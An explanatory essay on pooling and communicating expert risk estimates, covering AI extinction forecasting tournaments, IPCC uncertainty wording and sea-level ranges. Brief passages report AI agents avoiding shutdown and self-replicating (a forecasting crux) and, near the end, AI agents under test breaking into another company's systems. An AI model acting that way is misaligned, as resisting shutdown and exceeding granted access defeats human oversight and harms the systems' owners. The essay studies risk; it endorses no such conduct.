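The answer format may also have raised the figures. People who divide probability among several boxes tend towards equal shares, and an expert with no opinion who split the points equally would give catastrophe 20%. An expert who used only whole points could not choose anything between zero and 1%. Given the results of the survey of college graduates, it would be useful to know how the same panel would have answered a 1-in-X question.

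In the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the researchers warn against combining the 24 risks into one overall probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Adding up 18 risks of 10% gives 180%, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, but this counts the same disaster several times. If every catastrophe the experts had in mind also belonged under "dangerous capabilities", the overall probability would be only 21.5%. The panel's answers are compatible with any total from 21.5% to nearly 100%, and the researchers did not ask the experts for an overall probability.

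## Combining experts' figures and working through their disagreement

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a certain disaster will kill a tenth of humanity this century. They answer 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%, so the highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. A government that wants a single figure can pool the answers, which means combining them by a stated formula. It can also ask the experts to argue, hoping to bring their answers closer together.

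### Three formulas, three answers

The mean of the five answers is about 2.2%, and the median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. A third formula uses odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An answer of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the analyst multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.111 × 0.0101 × 0.001001 × 0.00010001 × 0.000001)^(1/5) ≈ 0.00065

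This converts to a probability of about 0.065%. For small probabilities, the method is close to averaging the orders of magnitude. If the disaster would kill 800 million people, expected deaths are about 18 million using the mean and about 500,000 using the geometric mean.

The table shows how much each result depends on one expert.

| Formula | Pooled figure | If the lowest answer becomes zero | If the highest answer becomes 50% |
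|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2% | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.065% | 0 | 0.10% |

If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other four answer. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did answer zero. Analysts can replace each zero with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number they pick. In this example, 1 in a billion gives a pooled figure of 0.016% and 1 in a trillion gives 0.004%.

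Taking the mean makes sense if one of the experts has the right picture of the world and nobody can tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, and the expert who said 10% contributes two percentage points to the mean. The formula for argument failure is a weighted mean of the same kind, so anyone who accepts Ord and colleagues' reasoning has some reason to prefer the mean for rare disasters. But the expert with the highest estimate largely determines the mean, and that person may have less than a one in five chance of being right.

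The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are all interpreting the same evidence, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The researcher Jaime Sevilla defended it in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021), partly because it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a discovery multiplies every expert's odds by ten. The arithmetic mean is 12.6% if the experts revise their answers before the analyst averages them, but 18.5% if the analyst averages the old answers and then applies the discovery. The geometric mean is 0.64% in either order.

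But the geometric mean can also contradict something all the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives nuclear war a 1% chance of causing extinction and an engineered pandemic 0.01%, while another gives the same two figures the other way round. Both put the total at 1.01%. The geometric mean is about 0.1% for each danger, which adds up to only 0.2%. The ordinary means add up to 1.01%, the total both experts gave.

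The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of participants' forecasts. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the median was more accurate than individual forecasts on short-run questions by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling forecaster and one in the top sixth. The median also limits the influence of a panel member who exaggerates to sway the result. For a rare disaster this is also a drawback, because an expert who has noticed a real danger that the others missed will hardly affect the median either.

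An analyst who knows why the experts differ can choose a formula that suits that reason when combining their figures. Usually nobody knows why, so it is safest to publish all five answers beside any pooled figure.

### Thousands of answers

A larger panel doesn't remove the problem. The research group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the mean was about three times the median. It had 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, each put to a different group.

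| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean exceeds the median in all three versions because a minority gave very high answers. The third version describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The narrower event can't be more probable, yet the median answer for it was twice as high, possibly because naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

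Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% in support of "a broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. The survey gives some support to a consensus that the risk is not negligible, but it doesn't show a consensus that the risk is at least 10%, because 62% of respondents to the question that produced the 38% figure gave a lower chance.

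### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

All three formulas count every expert equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described a method he had developed that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analyst asks them about quantities in their own field whose values the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

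With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her lower value, nine between that and her median, nine between her median and her upper value, and one above it. Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. Expert B overconfidently gives ranges that are too narrow, so his counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored, through bad luck. His standard approximation gives a score of 0.83 for A and less than 1 in 700,000 for B.

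The analyst multiplies this score by a second one, which rewards narrow ranges because an expert could otherwise pass the test by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Narrower ranges can't make up for B's poor first score, because the second score varies far less than the first. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted mean of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

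Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, applied the method to a possible climate catastrophe in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked 22 specialists how much the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. For a world 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the weighted median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. For 2°C of warming, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres. When melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater were included, the hotter world had a 5% chance of a total rise of more than two metres. The experts' estimates were less certain than those in assessments published six years earlier, mainly because researchers had come to doubt how well they understood the flow of ice into the sea.

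Ice sheets suit Cooke's method because scientists measure them every year, so the analyst can write test questions similar to the real ones. But the test concerned ice under present conditions, and an expert who understands those may still misjudge how a much warmer ice sheet breaks up. The method also can't check how well experts judge very small probabilities. In a test of twenty questions, only about one true answer should fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95% point, which is barely enough to check a 1 in 20 chance, let alone 1 in 1,000.

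Cooke's approach would be harder to use for a war or an engineered pandemic, because nobody has a set of similar questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked participants to try to persuade each other.

### Four months of argument

The 169 participants in the institute's 2022 tournament first made their forecasts in private. In the second stage, specialists and superforecasters worked in separate teams. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants explained their answers in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

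Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the incentives to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions about the distant future, whose answers nobody could check in time, the organisers also used reciprocal scoring. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's results, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

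The table gives the final medians for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The specialist figures for AI come only from AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

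The specialists' figure was about twice the superforecasters' for any catastrophe and about eight times theirs for extinction from AI. The groups were closest on nuclear war.

Forecasts of extinction from AI were among the few that moved noticeably. The AI specialists' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure. The gap fell by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell only from 12 to 8. Karger also warned that the debate may not have caused the change, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the specialists. The change also only just passed a standard statistical test, which assumes that forecasts are independent. These were not, because the forecasters had spent months on the same teams.

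Some of the exchanges suggest why argument achieved so little. Karger recalled a specialist who cited the figures in Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Neither took the argument any further. On other questions, people changed their forecasts when a teammate pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

Participants have blamed the format too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most of them with anonymous usernames. Another had wanted live calls to examine the disagreements. These complaints suggested that a smaller group with more time and better conversation might agree.

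### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that possibility in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it fairly likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while all the worried participants were specialists. They spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

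The event was extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a human population below one million for at least a million years. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. That development came from outside the project, so these three changes don't show that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

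Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, both during the project and in later surveys. The institute therefore looked for the beliefs that separated them and found four disagreements: how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for a very capable AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

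The two groups hardly differed on some large questions. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. The institute also asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the human population and a severe loss of well-being. The median answers were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

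Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their agreement over a thousand years is still weaker than it looks. The broader question covers many outcomes less severe than extinction, so two people can both answer 35% when one is thinking of a miserable society and the other of extinction.

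The participants also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments that relied on several steps of theory. The worried group compared advanced AI with the arrival of humans on new continents, where many large mammals soon died out. Neither starting point is foolish, and no experiment shows which is the better guide.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

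A more modest aim than agreement is to find an event that would move the two sides closer if it happened. The institute calls a question about such an event a crux. The best crux in the 2023 project was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The answer would matter to both sides, but less than one might expect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would then raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Consistency requires that a person's present estimate equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If the finding doesn't come, a sceptic at 0.1% should therefore move to

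(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

A "yes" would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten, but they think there is a 99% chance that their estimate will hardly change. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the question could be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The institute had meanwhile been developing a systematic way to find such questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Interviewers asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for a nearer event, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that figure. Interviewees could then say what would matter next if that event had happened, and the answers formed a tree.

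The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for an outsider to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which combines how much the forecasters' beliefs would be expected to change with how likely that change is. They expressed it as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

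For example, someone might put the risk at 1% and think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.4%, and if not, she will lower it to 0.4%. A question about that event would score around 10%. Few real questions score that high. The highest-scoring new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities failing to respond effectively, averaged 6.3%. Another, which scored 3.6%, was about whether AI systems would do serious administrative harm by 2030, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

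McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, the best of which scored only 0.28%. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. However, the method takes a lot of work, and eight people made the ratings. Nobody yet knows whether they will revise their beliefs as they predicted. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while the specialists valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions, so evidence that changes one group's beliefs may not change the other's.

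### Why the gap survived

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must assign the same probability to an event if three conditions hold. They must have the same prior, which is the probability they would assign before seeing their separate evidence, and they must revise it by the rules of probability. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

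Scientists can sometimes reach agreement just by hearing each other's figures. Suppose two honest scientists both start by putting the chance of disaster at 1%, and each then runs a separate test. The first finds evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by ten, so she announces 9.2%. The second finds evidence that divides the odds by ten and announces 0.1%. Since each knows where the other started, each can work out what the other found. The two results cancel out, so both scientists return to 1%.

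They don't settle on the mean of their two figures, which would be 4.7%. If both tests had multiplied the odds by ten, both scientists would have announced 9.2% and should then have moved to about 50%. The right answer can therefore lie outside the range of the experts' figures, where no average can fall. Karger similarly warned that, in the tournament, the truth was not guaranteed to lie between the two groups' medians.

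Experts who still disagree after months of discussion must fail to meet at least one of Aumann's conditions. The obvious possibility is that they have different priors. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 0.001%, and both accept evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. The first moves to 53% and the second to 0.01%, so the gap in percentage points grows even though they agree about the evidence. Two findings from the institute fit this explanation. The groups in the 2023 project began from different comparisons, and tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. That pattern suggests their estimates reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which specific facts about AI would do little to change.

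Experts' disagreement would be easier to resolve if it came from a gap in knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. This may be because reading about the dangers alarmed people, or because people who were already alarmed read more. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their estimates stayed close to 0.1%, which is evidence against ignorance being the main cause of the disagreement.

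Distrust may also have stopped participants from treating the other side's figures as evidence. If worried people choose to become specialists, a superforecaster can attribute the specialists' high estimates to that worry rather than to special knowledge. Passages from the tournament's report, quoted in readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, give some support to this explanation. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusual in other ways.

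The bias could also run in the other direction. Karger said that three superforecasters had declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong, while some of the most worried specialists may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part. Distrust explains why participants ignored one another's numbers, but it explains less well why they resisted arguments they could summarise accurately, because an argument can be sound whoever makes it.

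The remaining explanation is that decisive evidence will come too late. The best crux for 2030 would close only a twentieth of the gap, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who disagreed about long-run risks had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that the delay also changes how people reason. A forecaster who expects any mistakes to be exposed next year has reason to look for them, while one forecasting for 2100 can keep collecting evidence for what she already believes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

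These explanations can all be true at once. The evidence for different starting points seems to me the strongest, because that difference persisted among people who had read the same material and understood each other. Late evidence then prolongs the disagreement, because the facts that could outweigh a bad prior are not yet available.

### What the first results show

The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but they made different mistakes. Both underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome of each of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

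| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so the results would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. The questions were far from independent, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress could have produced all four results. The forecasts also predated ChatGPT's release.

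Both the superforecasters and the specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate.

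Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Their pooled median may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters, much as Cooke's method does, would not favour either side's view of extinction risk.

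The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the specialists understood the pace of AI better, but much weaker evidence about whether such systems will kill anyone.

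Until then, Karger advises against using a figure between the two groups' forecasts. He would rather analysts repeat a calculation with each group's figures, as Clancy did when he asked whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy's results depended greatly on whose forecasts he used. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction from AI exceeds 0.1%, both 0.38% and 3% justify it, so the groups' disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on which group is right, and a pooled figure would hide that.

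## Writing down what has been agreed

After experts have compared their figures, someone has to draft a text they will all sign. The wording can leave out information the experts had, and readers may misinterpret it. The IPCC has been revising its rules on both problems since 2000.

### How the IPCC words uncertainty

Teams of scientists write each IPCC report and revise it after comments from other experts and from governments. Delegates of the member governments, which include oil exporters and low-lying island states, then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that their chapters don't support. The delegates accept the chapters without editing them line by line.

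*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the two scales that IPCC authors have used since. The likelihood scale assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases. The table compares it with the likelihood scale in the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, which covered the 2007 report on the impacts of climate change.

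| Phrase | 2007 report on impacts | 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | 0–1% |

The other scale is for confidence, or how far the authors trust the finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". The 2007 report on impacts attached odds to each level, so "low confidence" meant about a 2 in 10 chance of being right. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the odds and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. "Low confidence" in a finding about a disaster now means that the evidence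 is weak or the experts disagree, not that the disaster is improbable, though a hurried reader could easily think so.

The authors should choose a scale based on how much they know. If they know only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they give a level of confidence if they can, but not a likelihood. They give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. They must also publish what the guidance calls a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

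### From 1 in 200 to 1 in a billion

The lowest phrase on the scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability from zero to 1%. It applies both to a danger with a 1 in 200 chance of happening and to one with a 1 in a billion chance, although the first is five million times as probable. If the event would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are 40 million in the first case and eight in the second. The phrase would also cover both the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38%) and the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid striking this century (1 in 120,000).

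The scale suits most climate findings well enough, because policymakers usually need to know whether an outcome has a 5% or a 50% chance. Authors can also give finer estimates, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Mastrandrea and colleagues preferred a numerical range to the phrases whenever authors had enough information, and encouraged them to put figures on extreme outcomes. But authors need high confidence to give a probability, and they seldom have it about the rarest outcomes, so these are likely to get no probability.

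### What readers take the words to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC defines them. In an experiment published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences from the 2007 report and wrote down the probability they thought each one conveyed. Some had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers next to the phrase in each sentence. Readers gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended, even when they had the table, and their answers varied with their views on climate change. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought the answers closer to the definitions. A study published in 2014 found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages.

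Some of the shift towards 50% may come from careless answers, because someone guessing at a probability near zero can only guess too high. But carelessness would affect every group, so it does not explain why putting the numbers in the sentence helped. The experiments used phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and did not test how people read a risk of 1 in a million. Adding a number in brackets would also do little for such a risk if the number were "less than 1%".

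Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that readers may interpret the same phrase differently when the consequences are more serious, and that they react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. The guidance suggests stating both chances.

### The ice that the 2007 range left out

The sea rises as its water warms and expands, as mountain glaciers melt, and as the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice. An ice sheet can lose ice by melting or by sliding faster into the sea. By the mid-2000s satellites had shown several large glaciers speeding up, which the computer models of the time could not reproduce. The IPCC's 2007 report left this acceleration out of its main range because its authors could not agree on how to project it.

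That range was 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The previous report, in 2001, had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. The top of the range had fallen by a third while the news from the ice sheets was getting worse. Some of the fall came from the reports using different end dates and treating uncertainty differently.

The authors labelled the range as excluding rapid changes in ice flow and wrote that they understood these too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise. They added that if the flow increased in step with warming, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. But people who quoted the range often didn't mention this exclusion.

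Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later interviewed participants about why an earlier consensus on West Antarctica had broken down. New observations had undermined the old projections, but the way the IPCC selected its authors and divided them into groups had also made agreement harder. The same experts, grouped differently, might have produced a range that included the ice.

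The IPCC's 2013 report included an estimate for faster ice flow, and its range for sea-level rise by 2100 under the highest emissions reached 98 centimetres. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions. It stated separately, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. It called this a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome and drew it as a separate line on the chart.

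A coastal engineer reading the 2021 report knows that a rise of two metres is possible, which the main range in 2007 did not show, but still cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. The label "low-likelihood" is little help, because the IPCC's glossary applies it to outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known", and an outcome with an unknown probability may not be unlikely. The IPCC drew on the Bamber study for its separate line, but did not adopt the study's estimate of a 5% chance of a rise above two metres in a world 5°C warmer.

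In 2025 governments approved an outline for the next report's volume on physical science. One full chapter covers abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points, but the chapter's title does not require the authors to give probabilities.

### Do consensus bodies understate extremes?

Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007) that consensus had been valuable when governments needed to know whether people were warming the planet. Once governments accepted this, they also needed to know about the outcomes on which experts disagreed, and a process that keeps only what everyone accepts tends to leave those outcomes out. Their main example was the ice sheets.

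In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer reviewed past predictions, including those for sea level and Arctic sea ice, and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought scientists did this because they value restraint and fear the embarrassment of a false alarm more than that of a missed danger. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected catastrophic warming and asked the IPCC for a special report on it. Baum agrees in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) that the literature gives hotter scenarios less attention than their probability warrants.

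Baum also argues that the less certain a disaster's severity is, the more likely it usually is to pass the threshold for a global catastrophe. Suppose the best estimate is that a certain amount of warming would kill 5% of humanity, the threshold is 10%, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve. The chance of passing the threshold is about 1 in 32,000 if the standard deviation is 1.25 percentage points, but 1 in 44 if it is 2.5 points. The best estimate is the same in both cases, so a panel that publishes only its best estimate, or trims its range to what everyone accepts, can hide most of the risk of catastrophe.

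This argument depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows for climate change, and it could make almost any poorly understood danger look like a global catastrophe. Baum largely accepts this and would place the burden of proof on those who say a danger can't be that severe. Others have drawn milder conclusions from the same uncertainty. Baum cites the economist William Nordhaus, who thought climate change might not be catastrophic even for individual countries.

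Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues in 2022 that climate researchers already overused one very high emissions scenario, which the three considered implausible. Both sides can be right, because studies may assume extreme emissions and still neglect what extreme warming would do to food supplies or politics. IPCC authors have also exaggerated, claiming without good evidence in the 2007 report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The IPCC expressed regret in 2010, and an outside review of its procedures followed. Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance partly in response to that review.

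The ice-sheet case is good evidence that a search for consensus can remove an extreme outcome from the headline figure. The evidence for a general bias is weaker, because Brysse and her colleagues examined selected predictions, and the main projections of average temperature have been fairly accurate. A fairer test would take every range the IPCC has published for a specific date and count how often the result fell above it and how often below. Even this test would provide little evidence about catastrophes, because they lie outside most of those ranges.

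### Numbers and colours

Astronomers avoid some of these problems by publishing a simpler rating alongside the probability. They adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to tell the public how seriously to take a newly found asteroid. It runs from 0 to 10 in five colours, from white to red, and combines the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, in the yellow zone, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the official description of level 3, further observations will most likely reduce the rating to zero, as they did for 2024 YR4.

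Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a similar scale for everything that might end humanity in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*. It has six colours, from white to purple, based mainly on the chance of human extinction within 100 years. They consider plain probabilities a poor way to communicate such risks because precise figures, such as one survey's 19% chance of extinction this century, imply knowledge that nobody has. They recommend intervals that each span a factor of 100, partly because the response to a danger is often much the same over a wide range of probabilities. A government would prepare for an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting in nearly the same way as for one with a 25% chance.

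They rated AI red; nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology orange; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; and asteroids green. With intervals this wide, an estimate that is ten times too high will still get the right colour about half the time. But two risks with the same colour can differ almost a hundredfold, and two nearly equal risks get different colours if they fall on either side of a boundary.

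The ratings also contain judgements that readers can't see from the colours. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a very severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. But they propose treating any global catastrophe as having at least a 1 in 100 chance of leading to extinction, since one disaster may set off others. That is 100 to 1,000 times Oman's figure, enough to move nuclear war by at least one colour. They also mention that expert estimates for AI range from "impossible" to "inevitable", but they give AI a single colour.

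The Torino scale works better than colour ratings for AI or synthetic biology because the probability behind each Torino rating comes from an orbit that other astronomers can recalculate. Those colour ratings depend on the judgement of the people who assign them, so each should be published with those people's names, figures and reasons.

### Statements on AI

The one-sentence statement on extinction from AI, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, left out almost everything that its signatories might have disputed. The Center explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted people to see how many others shared that concern. An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so anyone who feared AI but opposed a pause had a reason not to sign. The May statement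 asked for no particular policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was effective evidence that concern was widespread and respectable, but nobody can use it to decide how much to spend on safety.

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, describes the disagreement at length. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Computer Weekly reported that the 2024 interim edition set out differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks, including a loss of control over AI. The 2026 edition, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the evidence on loss of control and again reports that experts differ widely on how likely it is. It gives no joint probability. Governments nominate advisers but, unlike at the IPCC, do not approve the text line by line.

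Recording disagreement keeps extreme views from being left out, as the possibility of faster ice loss was in 2007. But "some experts consider this likely and others implausible" could describe an even split or one dissenter among a hundred. A count or a distribution of answers, like the one AI Impacts published from its survey, would remove the ambiguity.

The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to serve in a personal capacity for three years. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel states in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The panel's remit excludes military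 uses of AI, so it will not assess some of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This rule is looser than the IPCC's and allows faster publication. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. A similar requirement kept rapid ice loss out of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise. Under its mandate, the panel must also document disagreements, so it can include a danger that only some members take seriously.

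The report's executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without saying how likely that is. In September the panel published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but added that this uncertainty was not evidence that people would keep control. That caveat guards against reading a missing probability as a low one. The press release is less restrained and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Readers who see such strong language without a probability will guess one themselves.

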